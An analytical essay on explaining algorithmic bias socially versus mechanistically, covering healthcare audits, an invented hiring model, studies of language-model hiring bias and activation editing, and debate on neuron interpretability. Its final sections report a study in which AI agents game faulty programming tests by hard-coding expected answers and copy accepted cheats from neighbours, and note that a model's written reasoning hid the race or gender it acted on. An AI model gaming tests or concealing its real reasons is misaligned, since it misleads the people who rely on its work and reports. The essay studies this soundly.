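The paper defines a social determinant as a variable that describes a context people share, such as a neighborhood or an institution, rather than an individual. Social forces must substantially shape how the variable differs between contexts. If the variable is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not depend on the characteristic being averaged. School funding per pupil in a zip code qualifies, but the zip code itself doesn't, because it is only a label for an area and can't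 be improved.

One of the paper's examples uses census data on African American women in California. Their median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. The gap shows how much race and sex alone leave out, but it's not very surprising, since the deprivation index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage.

The breast cancer study is more informative. It uses about 54,000 screening records from around 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, a health system with urban and rural hospitals. Among White women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the least and most deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. OSF HealthCare used the same screening guideline everywhere, so different local recommendations can't explain the gap. An audit that only compared racial groups would not have shown this gap.

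The paper then simulates what earlier screening might achieve. With 10,000 screenings in the poorer region and its existing age pattern, about 1,367 led to early detection. With the richer region's age pattern, about 1,461 did, or 7% more. But the simulation assumes that women in the poorer region start screening earlier, without testing whether better transport or more clinics would lead them to do so. The paper states that it draws no causal conclusions about structural barriers. By Ross's test, the simulation estimates the value of fixing the problem but doesn't identify which structure to change.

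Area measures also can't replace race. They might capture the effects of distance and poverty on spending in the Obermeyer case, but two patients from the same street can still have different experiences with the same doctor. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to add data on travel, working hours and patients' relationships with their doctors to the claims records, and estimate how much of the $1,801 gap each explanation accounts for.

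## Hiring models and the view from inside the network

Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that keeps recommending men over women for senior executive jobs at a technology company. SHAP gives a simple reason why the model prefers one man, X, to one woman, Y. His 10 years of leadership experience add 0.4 to his score, and her 7 years add only 0.2 to hers.

Auditors then find that the company trained the model on its hiring data from 2000 to 2020, in which 85% of executives were men. The model also subtracts 0.1 per year for career gaps longer than six months. Among female candidates, 40% have gaps, averaging 2.5 years. Among male candidates, 10% have gaps, averaging one year. If all these gaps are long enough to count, the average penalties are

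women: 0.40 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

men: 0.10 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01

So the rule puts women 0.09 behind on average, which is less than half the difference that leadership experience makes between X and Y.

An auditor could find this rule by inspecting the model, but explaining why women are four times as likely to have gaps requires knowing who looks after children. The example illustrates this well, but its 85% figure doesn't show that the company favored men unless we know how many women applied. The auditors also complain that the model ignores location, which limits the jobs mothers can take. A model with no information about where applicants live can't lower anyone's score for it, although location may have limited the experience women gained before they applied.

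Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest four remedies:

- Cap the contribution of continuous experience at +0.2.
- Add a "diverse experience" feature that gives credit for varied careers, including those with gaps.
- Add 500 profiles of successful executives who had gaps of one to three years, at least half of them women, to the training data.
- Require human review of any candidate whom the model ranks lower mainly because of career gaps, if the difference in score is more than 0.2.

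Three of these change the model or its data, and the review changes company policy. None changes the wider structure, such as who looks after children or what childcare costs. They may be sensible fixes, but Smart and Kasirzadeh exaggerate when they say that they "address the fundamental causes". The review rule would miss a woman with a two-year gap, because she loses exactly 0.2.

### Language models that favor women and Black candidates

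The invented model reproduces the bias in its company's hiring records. Employers now also screen applicants with large language models. These learn from huge amounts of text rather than one company's records, and they can have the opposite bias.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real resumes from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender but left the qualifications alone. They tested commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes).

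Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts the instructions seemed to work, and the open models' average racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, favoring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral still recommended 52.8% of Black candidates and 39.8% of White ones when the prompt combined Meta's culture text with an anti-bias instruction warning that a hiring system might favor one group "even with good intentions".

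Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, ran a similar test in Japanese. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so a model that copied Japanese hiring would probably favor men. The researchers put 60 resumes into the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and asked five models to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Across the five models, female names raised the overall score by an average of 0.162 points. The preference was statistically significant in four models, and the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, leaned the same way. The models even rated women higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture.

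This is a small effect, and an instruction to ignore names and gender didn't significantly reduce it. Removing the names made the male and female versions of each prompt identical, so it necessarily almost eliminated the effect. Claude had converted the resumes from American ones, so the study tests how models respond to Japanese prompts better than it tests how they judge Japanese careers.

Smart and Kasirzadeh write that the invented model's bias "reflects decades of systemic exclusion of women from leadership roles". Women have faced such exclusion in the United States and Japan, yet these language models favor them. So we can't infer a model's bias, or the explanation for it, from the history of the society around it. We have to test the model and then find out how its training produced the result.

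These tests also don't show that women score higher than men overall. Changing only the name can't reveal a penalty for career gaps, because a man and a woman with the same gap lose the same amount. If the invented model added 0.05 to every woman's score because of her name, the gap rule would still leave women 0.04 behind men on average.

### Removing the bias without explaining it

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. The activations at one layer of a network form a long list of numbers, or a vector, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. At each layer, the edit for race works like this:

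1. Run the model on synthetic texts about White and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, and scale the whole vector to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩). Here ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r lies along u.
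4. When the model reads a resume, move each activation vector v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

They do the same for gender. As an invented example, suppose the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves one candidate's activation from 2.8 to 2 and another's from 0.9 to 2. The two candidates no longer differ along this direction, and the rest of each activation vector stays the same.

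The table gives the percentage of candidates recommended for interview when the prompt included Meta's culture text, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

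Mistral's gap fell from 11.6 points to about half a point. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as Howard or Georgetown, even though Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to find the directions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%. That is true of the averages, but with one of the instructions Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points. The edit also changed how many people the models recommended. Mistral recommended fewer Black candidates and about as many White candidates as before, while Gemma-3 12B recommended more of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this doesn't explain why Gemma-3 12B recommended more candidates from both groups.

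### Where the preference might come from

The edit doesn't depend on why the models favor these groups. Karvonen and Marks tested one possible reason, that the praise of diversity on Meta's careers page had combined with the instructions against discrimination. When they deleted the passages about diversity, the commercial models' preferences stayed about as strong. By Ross's causal test, those passages explain little of the bias.

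The preference might also come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and could pick it up from what people write about hiring and discrimination. Or it may come from later alignment training, in which developers reward the answers that people approve of. Developers trying to avoid discrimination against women could overcorrect. Hoffstedde and colleagues lean toward alignment training because the Western commercial models showed stronger preferences than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. But the five models differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish the cause.

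Past discrimination could explain a hiring model that favors men, and the reaction against discrimination could explain one that favors women. This makes it easy to find a social structure that fits any result, so a social explanation of this kind needs evidence beyond the bias it is meant to explain.

Researchers could test whether a hiring preference came from pretraining or later training by giving the same resumes to a base model, which has only had pretraining, and to the finished model. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, researchers could compare the probability each model assigns to "Yes" after each resume. A preference that appears only in the finished model probably came from later training, while one that is equally strong in both more likely came from pretraining. Developers could also repeat the alignment training with different examples of hiring decisions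 and check whether the preference changes.

Mechanistic interpretability could help here. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the neurons of finetuned models with those of their base versions, which helped reveal behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. It also reports that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The paper doesn't cover hiring, but a similar result there would make both explanations partly right. For instance, pretraining might teach a model to recognize gender, and alignment training might teach it to favor women.

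### Are neurons readable?

Comparing neurons is most useful if people can tell what each one does. Smart and Kasirzadeh warn in a footnote that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents this as an established finding, but several researchers challenged it in late 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. On this view, many neurons that seem to mix concepts grew from one concept into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job.

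Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

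In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model could use these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. A network may also be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

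So the footnote now looks too pessimistic, although Smart and Kasirzadeh's main argument never depended on neurons being hard to read.

### Why each explanation needs the other

Karvonen and Marks show that people can remove a bias without knowing its origin, but their method works on a model that responds to race or gender itself. It wouldn't remove the career-gap rule in the invented hiring model, because that rule subtracts the same amount from men and women with the same gap. It also wouldn't have fixed the healthcare algorithm, which didn't use race and went wrong because of its label. In such cases, people have to know what a career gap or a low medical bill means in someone's life before deciding whether the model should rely on it.

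A social explanation has the opposite weakness, since an engineer who knows that women do more childcare still can't tell whether a particular model penalizes career gaps, let alone which part of the network does it. But knowing where a preference comes from can help with the next model. If a certain kind of alignment training produces the preference for women, developers can change that training instead of editing every new model.

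### Do the weights and inputs explain everything?

A critic could repeat that a model's output follows from its weights and input. Society can influence the output only through these two, so perhaps the social structure adds nothing to the explanation.

An experiment on AI agents helps to answer this, although its author doesn't discuss socio-structural explanation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that just returned the test's expected answer. They could report the problem instead.

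Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model with fixed weights. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

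The weights can't explain the difference between 44% and 2%, because they were the same in both groups. The critic is right that the inputs explain it, since each agent read its neighbors' code, but the agents read different code because they had different places in the network. To explain why cheating spread, we need to know who was connected to whom and what those neighbors had done. The inputs only explain how the social influence reached the model.

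The 44% and 2% don't isolate the neighbors' effect, because after the first round Vaid didn't control which agents had cheating neighbors. The experiments that changed one thing at a time are better evidence. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In a separate experiment, agents saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, and 96% copied it. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. These changes pass Ross's test, since they altered the agents' behavior without altering the weights.

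Experimental networks are very simple social structures, closer to Garfinkel's grading curve than to a housing market. The effects of these networks also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. So an agent's position helps explain why it cheated when another copy of the same model didn't, but we need to look at the model and its training to explain why Claude behaved differently in a similar position.

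Vaid also looked for the influence inside Llama-3.1-8B. A probe measured how closely the activations resembled those of a model that had been told cheating was allowed, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (permission to cheat). The score was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the model treats acceptance as permission.
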